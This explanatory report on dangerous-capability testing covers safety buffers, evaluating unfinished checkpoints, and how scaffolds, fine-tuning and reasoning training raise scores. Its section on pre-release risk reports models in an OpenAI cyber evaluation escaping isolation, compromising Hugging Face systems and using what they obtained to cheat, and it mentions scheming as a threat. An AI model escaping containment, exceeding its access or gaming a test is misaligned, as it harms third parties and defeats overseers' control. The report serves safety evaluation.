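# Safety buffers in dangerous-capability evaluation: how much margin post-training gains require, and when testing an unfinished model is enough

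## Why do developers test models before they are finished?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Companies that build the most advanced models usually run these tests before release. Many have also published policies that tie safeguards to the results. Twelve companies issued or updated such a policy in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

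Developers often run these tests on a version that is still in training. The released version has had more training and often has better tools, so it may be more capable than the tested one. Developers allow for this difference with a safety buffer, which means they act at a lower test result than the one that would indicate a dangerous capability.

### From pre-training to release

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network a huge quantity of text, and often images and audio, while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal values (its weights) until the network predicts the material well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but does not reliably follow instructions.

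Everything after that is post-training. It commonly begins with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a chat interface, web access or a scaffold (a program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps). After that, the developer releases the model and later updates it. In practice the stages overlap, and developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

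Most companies disclose little about how long each stage lasts, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, documented the whole development of a family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It also released the checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its first "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

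| Checkpoint of the larger Olmo 3 model | Time since the start | Training still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Any snapshot during pre-training | before day 47 | the rest of pre-training and all post-training |
| Base model | about day 47 | instruction tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |
| After instruction tuning | about day 49 | preference tuning, reinforcement learning |
| First "Think" release | about day 56 | 21 more days of reinforcement learning |

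(Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other.) The last row matters most here. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for three weeks, using roughly 11% of the chip time that pre-training had taken, and published the stronger model as Olmo 3.1 Think. Anyone testing the first release would therefore have been testing a finished product that was also an early version of the next one.

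Evaluators could test any of these checkpoints, but the tests would not be equally informative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. During pre-training, evaluators can instead measure how well the model predicts specialist text, such as scientific papers, which gives a rough, continuous measure of what it has learned. After instruction tuning, they can give the model questions and tasks much as a user would.

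Testing late checkpoints has also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from making models larger. An early test therefore misses a part of development that now contributes substantially, though the amount varies widely between techniques and tasks.

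### What the test measures

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and the danger depends on who is using the model. A laboratory with equipment and trained staff faces different constraints from a novice, so the same model can help one much more than the other.

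The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI calls its threshold for cyberattack "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that a model at this level, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way.

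That describes what a model can do in the world, but a developer needs something it can score. An invented cyber test might have 100 tasks, each requiring the model to break into a simulated network. Security specialists estimate that a model at the danger threshold would solve about 60. The developer sets its trigger, the result at which it must act, at 40, which leaves a safety buffer of 20 tasks. If a checkpoint solves 25, training continues as planned. If it solves 43, the developer must follow its policy, which might require a deeper investigation or stronger security, even though the model may still be well short of dangerous.

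The 60 is the least certain number in this example. The Frontier Model Forum says that one of the hardest parts of an assessment is judging real-world risk from a test score, and developers rely on comparisons with human experts and on expert opinion to do so.

The checkpoint's score of 25 is also uncertain because it depends on how well the testers handled elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that refuses to attack a network scores zero whether or not it has the skill, so evaluators often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review of testing practice at AI companies, Zach Stein-Perlman recommends that developers also fine-tune the model for the kind of work in the test, supply a good scaffold and tools, and allow repeated attempts where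 a real attacker would have them. He also recommends reading the transcripts, since a model may fail a task because of a broken tool that is easy to fix. Poor elicitation can hide almost all of a model's ability. On one class of cyber tests, Google's researchers used basic techniques to raise the score from 5% to 100%.

### Reasons for testing early

One reason developers test models before they are finished is that testing takes time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with older models take days. A closer study of a model near a danger threshold, in which experts check whether it removes a specific obstacle to harm, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if the findings raise new questions. Simulations of a whole threat, such as an experiment in which novices attempt a chain of laboratory steps with and without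 the model, require so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

Two weeks is short compared with the months of pre-training, but longer than the nine days Olmo 3 spent in post-training, and a team that keeps improving its release candidate may have to start the tests again with each new version. If serious testing begins only when training ends, the company has to delay a finished product or rush the tests. Stein-Perlman has criticised OpenAI for rushing its tests of GPT-4o and then for testing an unfinished version of o1. Early results also give a developer time to prepare safeguards before it needs them.

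Developers also test unfinished models because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, contrasts AI models with cars and toys. Testing before sale works for those products because the main risk falls on the buyer. A powerful model creates risks while it is still on the developer's own computers. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals while staff use it for internal work. The company can end the last two risks by switching the model off, but the weights would still exist and could be stolen.

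In 2025 this was mostly an argument about the future. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, the trouble began weeks earlier, when models still in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits; OpenAI patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. The case supports METR's claim that harm can occur before release. It is weaker evidence that early testing prevents such harm, since the break-in happened during a test. OpenAI has since described stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, as well as an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block its internal use.

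How early developers must test depends on the threat. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access, so a test shortly before release can catch that risk. Stein-Perlman wants developers to test for theft risk during training. He wants them to test before internal use for the risk of scheming, in which a model feigns good behaviour to gain power. He would also repeat the tests after release, as users and developers get better at drawing out the model's capabilities.

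### Two plans

Stein-Perlman distinguishes two ways to avoid releasing a dangerous model. A developer can test the model it will release, or it can test an earlier, similar model against a threshold so low that, if the earlier model stays below it, the later one is very unlikely to be dangerous.

A developer that tests the release model assumes that it will have enough time for a proper evaluation between the end of training and the release date, and that it will wait if the result is bad. It also assumes that users will get the model it tested. If the developer fine-tunes the model further or gives it new tools after the test, the result may no longer hold. Because the result arrives late, the developer also needs some other protection for the weeks when the model already exists and staff may already be using it.

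Testing an earlier model gives the developer more time, but the developer must then estimate the most that the remaining training could add and set the trigger below the danger threshold by more than that amount. The early model and the release model must also be similar enough for the same test to be informative about both. If the remaining training gives the model a new kind of skill, such as operating a computer, an upper limit based on past gains on the old tasks may not hold. A developer can make the forecast easier by giving the early checkpoint good post-training before the test, so that it is closer to the release model.

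Companies can combine the plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes testing several snapshots during training, then basing the final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring a different combination, in which they evaluate a nearby snapshot in depth and then use automated measurements to check that later changes to the model stay within bounds. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make conservative estimates of how far capabilities might move between snapshots.

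### What the buffer may have to cover

Most obviously, the buffer has to cover any training that remains. If the checkpoint that solved 25 tasks has three weeks of reinforcement learning left, the released model may solve more. A developer that tests the release model itself does not need this part of the buffer.

Weak elicitation makes a test understate what the model can already do. The checkpoint that solved 25 tasks might have solved 33 with a better scaffold, which a determined attacker may build. This gap exists under both plans, and a developer can narrow it by putting more effort into the test.

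The buffer may also have to cover enhancements that nobody has found yet, because users can learn to prompt a model better and programmers can write better tools for it without changing its weights. The Frontier Model Forum observes that such techniques often improve rapidly after a release, and suggests leaving room for them or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time. Similarly, Stein-Perlman says that a developer needs a smaller buffer if it repeats its tests more often. Without other information, he would repeat them every three months.

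In the invented cyber test, suppose that each of these sources could raise the score by up to 8 tasks and that the gains are additive. A checkpoint that solved 39 tasks would pass, one short of the trigger. The same model, with its training complete and a capable user in control, could later solve 63, past the danger threshold. A buffer of 20 tasks would cover the gains from any two of the three sources (16 tasks) but not from all three (24 tasks).

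## How much do tools, prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning add to a model?

The gains of 8 tasks in the cyber example were invented. Real post-training enhancements, which are techniques for raising a model's performance after pre-training, can add nothing or turn a failing score into a nearly perfect one. Much of the difference comes from the model's starting point. An enhancement adds a lot to a model that lacks something basic, such as the ability to follow instructions or remember its own reasoning, and usually much less to a model that testers have already equipped well.

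### A common unit for different gains

Enhancements help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Ten more percentage points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring all of them in training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. More training compute improves performance on a wide range of tasks, so one can ask how much more of it would have produced the same improvement as the enhancement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and calculate it in four steps:

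1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*. The result is the CEG.

Suppose a web browser raises a model's quiz score from 40% to 55%, and the model would need five times the training compute to score 55% without one. The browser's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then 5. Five times the compute would still be more useful overall, because it would also improve the model's programming, translation and much else.

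The third step is the hard one, because training a series of larger models to find *C′* would be very expensive. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published papers for cases in which a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the CEG must be above 20. When they found no such pair but had scores for several model sizes, they could fit a curve to the scores without the enhancement and read off the compute at which the curve reached *p\**.

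### Two worked cases

One of their examples is a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems by Karl Cobbe and colleagues. A language model attempted each of 7,500 training problems 100 times. Cobbe's team then fine-tuned the same model (trained it further on a small, specialised set of data) to predict which of these solutions were correct, and called the result a verifier. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions, the verifier rated them, and the system submitted the highest-rated one.

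A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model that Cobbe's team had fine-tuned to solve the problems directly. Pre-training used the same amount of text for both, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26, which fits a smaller model of 6.7 billion parameters; with exactly 6 billion, it would be 29. Because the smaller model did better, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is above 26.

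Training the verifier took about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pre-training. With the verifier, each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system had to write and rate 100 solutions instead of writing one.

The other example improves on Cobbe's verifier, which was trained only on final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck counted as good. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of the reasoning and trained a verifier on those judgements. This "process feedback" raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 percentage points over the best verifier trained on final answers.

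To convert 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues used a larger model that had taken roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute. With a verifier trained on final answers, it scored 72%, while the smaller model scored 52%. Multiplying compute by 200 had therefore added 20 points. They assumed a log-linear relationship, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Process feedback then takes the model 8/20 of the way on a logarithmic scale:

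CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The estimate assumes a straight line between two data points. The fine-tuning took only about 0.001% of pre-training compute, but people had to judge 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds each. CEG does not account for this kind of labor.

### Gains and costs by type

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives examples of each.

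| Type | Technique and estimated CEG | One-time cost (share of pre-training compute) | Cost per use (multiple of the plain model's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and others (Toolformer): above 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | Web browser (WebGPT): about 13 on questions needing long answers | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting | A few solved examples: from about 2 to above 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
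| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning ("chain of thought"): about 9 on some tests, less on others | none | up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS): above 10 on programming | none | about 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | Verifier: above 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Choosing among solutions | Fine-tuning and selection methods for AlphaCode: about 6 on programming | about 0.45% | under 2 |
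| Better training data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers: about 5 on science, above 67 on harder mathematics | about 10% | 1 |
| Better training data | Explanations written by a larger model: about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the study had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, meaning they improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Many had a CEG above 20. The one-time cost of an enhancement was typically below 1% of the cost of pre-training. Enhancements with larger gains tended to cost more, either in training or in use.

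A single technique's gain varies between tasks, and this variation matters as much for a safety buffer as the differences between types of technique. Toolformer gained nothing in translation even though it had a translation tool. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on examples of good answers and on human preferences. Its estimated CEG was above 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, which its training had optimised for, but it gained little or nothing on many standard language tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a typical CEG holds for, say, biology.

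### Why the estimates are rough

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and based their estimate for each enhancement on one paper. Many of their figures are lower bounds, so the true gains on the benchmarks used may be higher. But several other problems make the estimates too high.

Some of the larger models in the comparisons were poorly trained for their size. The largest version of PaLM, the Google model used to estimate the gain from step-by-step reasoning, was trained on too little text. A better-trained large model would have gained more from its extra compute, which would have lowered the estimate for step-by-step reasoning, one of the best-known techniques in the survey. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they got a CEG between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, compared with about 9 before. (On the eighth, the larger model did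 worse than the smaller one, which makes the ratio meaningless.) The newer tests also involved less mathematics, so training quality may not explain the whole drop.

Researchers also tend to report benchmarks on which their technique does well, and to compare it with extra compute where extra compute does badly. Davidson and colleagues added to this bias by generally keeping the highest gain they found on each benchmark. A high compute-equivalent gain (CEG) may only mean that more training doesn't help with the task. The fitted-curve method gave a CEG of 1,200,000 on one mathematics benchmark for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with a vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausible.

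A language model can't run a chemistry robot or play Minecraft at all without a scaffold. No amount of extra pre-training would match the gain from adding one, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has no meaning in these cases.

A developer also cannot simply multiply the gains of several enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques for the same task have diminishing returns, though they had too little data to test this. AlphaCode, a programming system, gives some idea of how gains combine. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with 1 billion parameters. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the additions slightly lowered the score.

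I would not set a buffer from any single row of the table. Together, the estimates support the looser claim that in particular areas, techniques that use little compute have sometimes brought gains that would otherwise have required at least ten times the training compute.

 

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published a more direct measurement. Its researchers tested a series of agents, each a language model in a scaffold, on 195 tasks from 12 families. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, solving programming puzzles and using the web to answer difficult questions. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight, and cybersecurity only 2%.

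METR first tested three versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The versions were the base model, the first public release and the June 2023 update. METR then kept the June version and improved the agent around it with a better message format, tools for browsing and editing files, and changes to the prompts. Finally, it had the model propose eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

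| Agent | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best agent | 38 ± 6% |

METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own improvements added 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant, so the true gain on such tasks may have been zero.

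These results favour testing a model after competent fine-tuning. If this had been a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer that tested the base model would have measured 5% and needed a 33-point buffer to cover the score of METR's best agent. A developer that tested the June version would have needed 8 points. The base model may also have failed some tasks only because it didn't reliably follow instructions.

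However, the experiment probably exaggerates the gap. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and more work would probably have raised its score. For some task families, METR had also tested an agent based on the later GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent had some success. This selected tasks within reach of the stronger agents, which may have widened the differences.

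Other features of the study could have led it to underestimate the gains. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous capabilities, for which OpenAI may have done less optimisation and left more room for improvement. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try several obvious techniques. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible. A poor scaffold could also lower the score. Two openly available agents, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

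### Large effects in newer scaffold studies

Both studies cover models only up to GPT-4. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools, so a simple prompt or tool may add less than it once did. Recent work has focused on scaffolds, and its results seem at first to contradict each other.

Some scaffolding effects are very large. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in several scaffolds and records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of HAL's general-purpose scaffold at about a hundredth of the cost. With cost and benchmark controlled for, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026)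 lists some of the accuracy gaps on HAL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a programming scaffold, and 34% in the general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively.

Gundlach and colleagues describe their analysis as a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data work under their guidance. Their results depend on using HAL's general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. Adjusting for cost may also hide part of the more expensive models' advantage. A different comparison, Exgentic, gave the opposite ranking, with the choice of model explaining more of the variation than the design of the agent, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026).

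In a more controlled experiment, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models in three scaffolds on the same questions, with three attempts at each and a plan fixed in advance. Changing only the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's results in two harnesses, or scaffolds. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and the score depends on how much of a game the model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Astra scored at most 62.7% in the "Standard" harness, which is the same for every company's models. It reached 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models.

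| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations to fit the model's memory.

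OpenAI had already shown the effect of these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show the same pattern. OpenAI also uses both features in its products, so the higher score is closer to what users can get.

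The model still mattered a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is in the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That 55-point gap is larger than the 37-point gap between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses.

NVIDIA claims an even larger difference for Claude Opus 5. Its agent system, which has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent is stuck, scored 100% on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for the model. NVIDIA acknowledges that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the reasoning settings and the evaluation set-up also differed.

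### Small effects

In February 2026 METR tested whether its scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It uses them to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Critics suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, because Anthropic and OpenAI had built these programming products for their own models.

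METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them. To allow for chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

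METR tested whether Claude Code was limited by its token budget, but quadrupling the budget barely changed its preliminary result. A likelier explanation is that both products are designed for a person to check in occasionally, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR's versions of the products were also still imperfect, and a model trained specially for Codex might have done better in it.

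*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open-weight models. Each attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. One model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one of the scaffolds. The choice of scaffold had more effect on token use. Another model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

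On SWE-bench, an older programming benchmark, the differences between scaffolds have narrowed as models have improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range narrowed only partly because scores near the top have less room to differ. The odds of success also varied less, by a factor of about 1.3 for the newer models compared with 2.3 for the older one. A scaffold of about 100 lines of code reached 76.8%, almost as high as a far more elaborate one.

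Public leaderboards can make the effect of scaffolding look larger. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median spread of 15.6 points between SWE-bench entries that use the same model in different scaffolds. But the entries came from different teams, which put in different amounts of effort. Even repeated entries with the same model and scaffold had a median spread of 5.4 points.

### Why the results differ

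The comparisons use different baselines. ReAct already gives a model what it needs to continue a task, and Claude Code mostly adds planning aids and helper agents. ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's models are trained to keep. Restoring it removed a serious handicap, much as instruction tuning did for the GPT-4 base model.

The task probably matters too. In programming, much of the earlier work stays in the files, where the model can reread it, but in an unfamiliar game the model has to remember what it has learned about the rules.

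A scaffold may also suit one model better than another. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to a particular research scaffold improved some models' scores on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, and lowered others'. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. A developer therefore can't measure the benefit of a scaffold on last year's model and assume the new model will gain as much.

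Finally, the studies measure different things. A scaffold that reaches the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost may not raise the score that a well-funded tester gets, but it could still matter for safety if it lets someone with little money afford an attack.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. *ReCreate* (2026) reports results for one model with five scaffolds. The model solved 147 software issues with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one of the five. Some of the extra 37 may be due to luck, since repeated attempts with a single scaffold would also have solved a few more.

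This is a reason to run several scaffolds in a dangerous-capability evaluation, including one that keeps the model's reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues recommend taking the best result when measuring a model's maximum capability. In the invented cyber test, a checkpoint might solve 25 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but not the same 25. An attacker who can tell whether a break-in has worked could try both scaffolds, so the developer should also count the tasks that the model solved in either scaffold.

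## How much does reinforcement learning for reasoning add?

METR's experiment measured what post-training had added to GPT-4 by 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon added a similar training stage. This stage can double a model's score on a mathematics contest with no further pre-training. A developer that tests a model before this stage therefore needs a much larger safety buffer than one that tests afterwards, at least for the skills the training improves.

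### How the training works

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version in detail. For each question, the training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning first.
2. A program rewards the correct answers. (A second reward encourages the right format.)
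3. An algorithm compares each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group. The result is the answer's advantage: *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this training can help with it.

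Nobody shows the model how to reason. During DeepSeek's run, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, because answers with more checking were more often right.

Instruction tuning instead trains a model to imitate answers that people wrote. DeepSeek argues that such answers often leave out the steps where the writer checks and reconsiders the work, and that imitation limits a model to the level of its examples. An automatic checker removes that limit and takes little compute. The checker in DeepSeek's run scored about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question), far more than people could realistically have judged.

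### Gains over one base model

DeepSeek applied this training to its base model, without instruction tuning, and called the result R1-Zero. During the run, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took about 198 hours on 512 chips, which would cost roughly $200,000 to rent.

The low starting point probably exaggerates the gain, since a base model may fail to give its answer in a usable form. A fairer baseline is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with more conventional post-training. V3 scored 39.2%, and the finished reasoning model, R1, scored 79.8%. The AIME questions were public before DeepSeek finished collecting its pre-training data, so the base model may have seen some of them. But the gap was just as wide on a Chinese mathematics contest held after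 the collection ended, where V3 scored 43.2% and R1-Zero 88.1%.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, R1 scored 49.2%, only 7 points above V3. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the answers took too long. A small gain can therefore simply mean that the developer hasn't yet trained the model for that kind of task.

R1 went through several more stages than R1-Zero, and DeepSeek published scores for the checkpoint after each one:

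| Checkpoint | Latest stage of training | AIME | Aider-Polyglot (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 6.7% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0% | 25.6% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 44.8% |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, partly on general requests | 79.8% | 53.3% |

At Dev2, the model's programming score was still less than half of R1's, but a tester who had only the mathematics scores might have concluded that the model was almost finished.

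### Epoch AI's estimate

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, expresses the benefit of reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic and up to three benchmarks, the CEG estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch believes that reasoning training added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

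Epoch calls these numbers highly uncertain. The companies don't disclose which base model each reasoning model came from, so Epoch had to guess the pairs. It assumed, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch also had few data points, and the test questions may have been in some models' training data. The estimates cover only early reasoning models, and developers have since put much more compute into reasoning training.

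Reasoning training raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks that Epoch checked, but made essentially no difference on about 10% of them. It helped a lot with contest mathematics, but little with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph. Epoch tentatively suggests that this is because developers can train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers. If so, cyberattack skills may gain more than laboratory biology skills, because a program can confirm that a break-in worked, while checking a biological protocol requires an experiment.

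The little direct evidence on security skills comes from a model with 8 billion parameters. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) attributes gains of 5.8 and 9.7 points on two cybersecurity benchmarks to reinforcement learning. The same training added 36 and 45 points on two tests of multi-step question answering that its training data didn't explicitly cover. Better instruction-following may account for some of this. Even so, a developer can't assume that a skill will stay the same just because the remaining training is about something else.

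### More of the compute now comes after pre-training

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). For GPT-4.5, Epoch gives round figures of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. It estimates that with reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give similar overall performance after only $20 million of pre-training.

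In that example, the post-training share rises from 1% to 9% with no increase in post-training spending. Epoch also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months. One tenfold increase would bring post-training to $20 million, as much as pre-training. Epoch believes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 in roughly this way, with heavy post-training on a smaller model, and so beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute.

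Such growth can't last once post-training takes up a large part of the compute budget. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted in 2025 that the slowdown might come within a year, after which compute for reasoning training would grow about fourfold a year, in line with total training compute.

These figures suggest that a testing schedule tied to pre-training compute could miss large gains in reasoning. Suppose a developer's policy requires new tests each time training compute grows fourfold. After $200 million of pre-training, $2 million of reinforcement learning raises the total by 1% and triggers no test. Yet by Epoch's central estimate, it could improve reasoning as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would.

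A developer could instead count effective compute, the compute a model would have needed to reach its level of capability without improved techniques. But the developer would still have to test the model to find out how much effective compute the new stage added.

### Gains from longer answers

A reasoning model does better partly because its training improved it and partly because it spends more computation on each answer. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking", and attributes roughly half of the gain to each. The effects multiply, so a tenfold gain would consist of a factor of about 3 from each.

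Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times as long, but even without it, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Some of the gain that Epoch credits to training therefore came from longer answers.

An evaluation with a fixed token limit can hide this second source of capability. A model that reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning fails the task, even if it was on the way to the right answer. Two checkpoints can then get the same score because both run out of tokens, although the later one would do much better with a higher limit.

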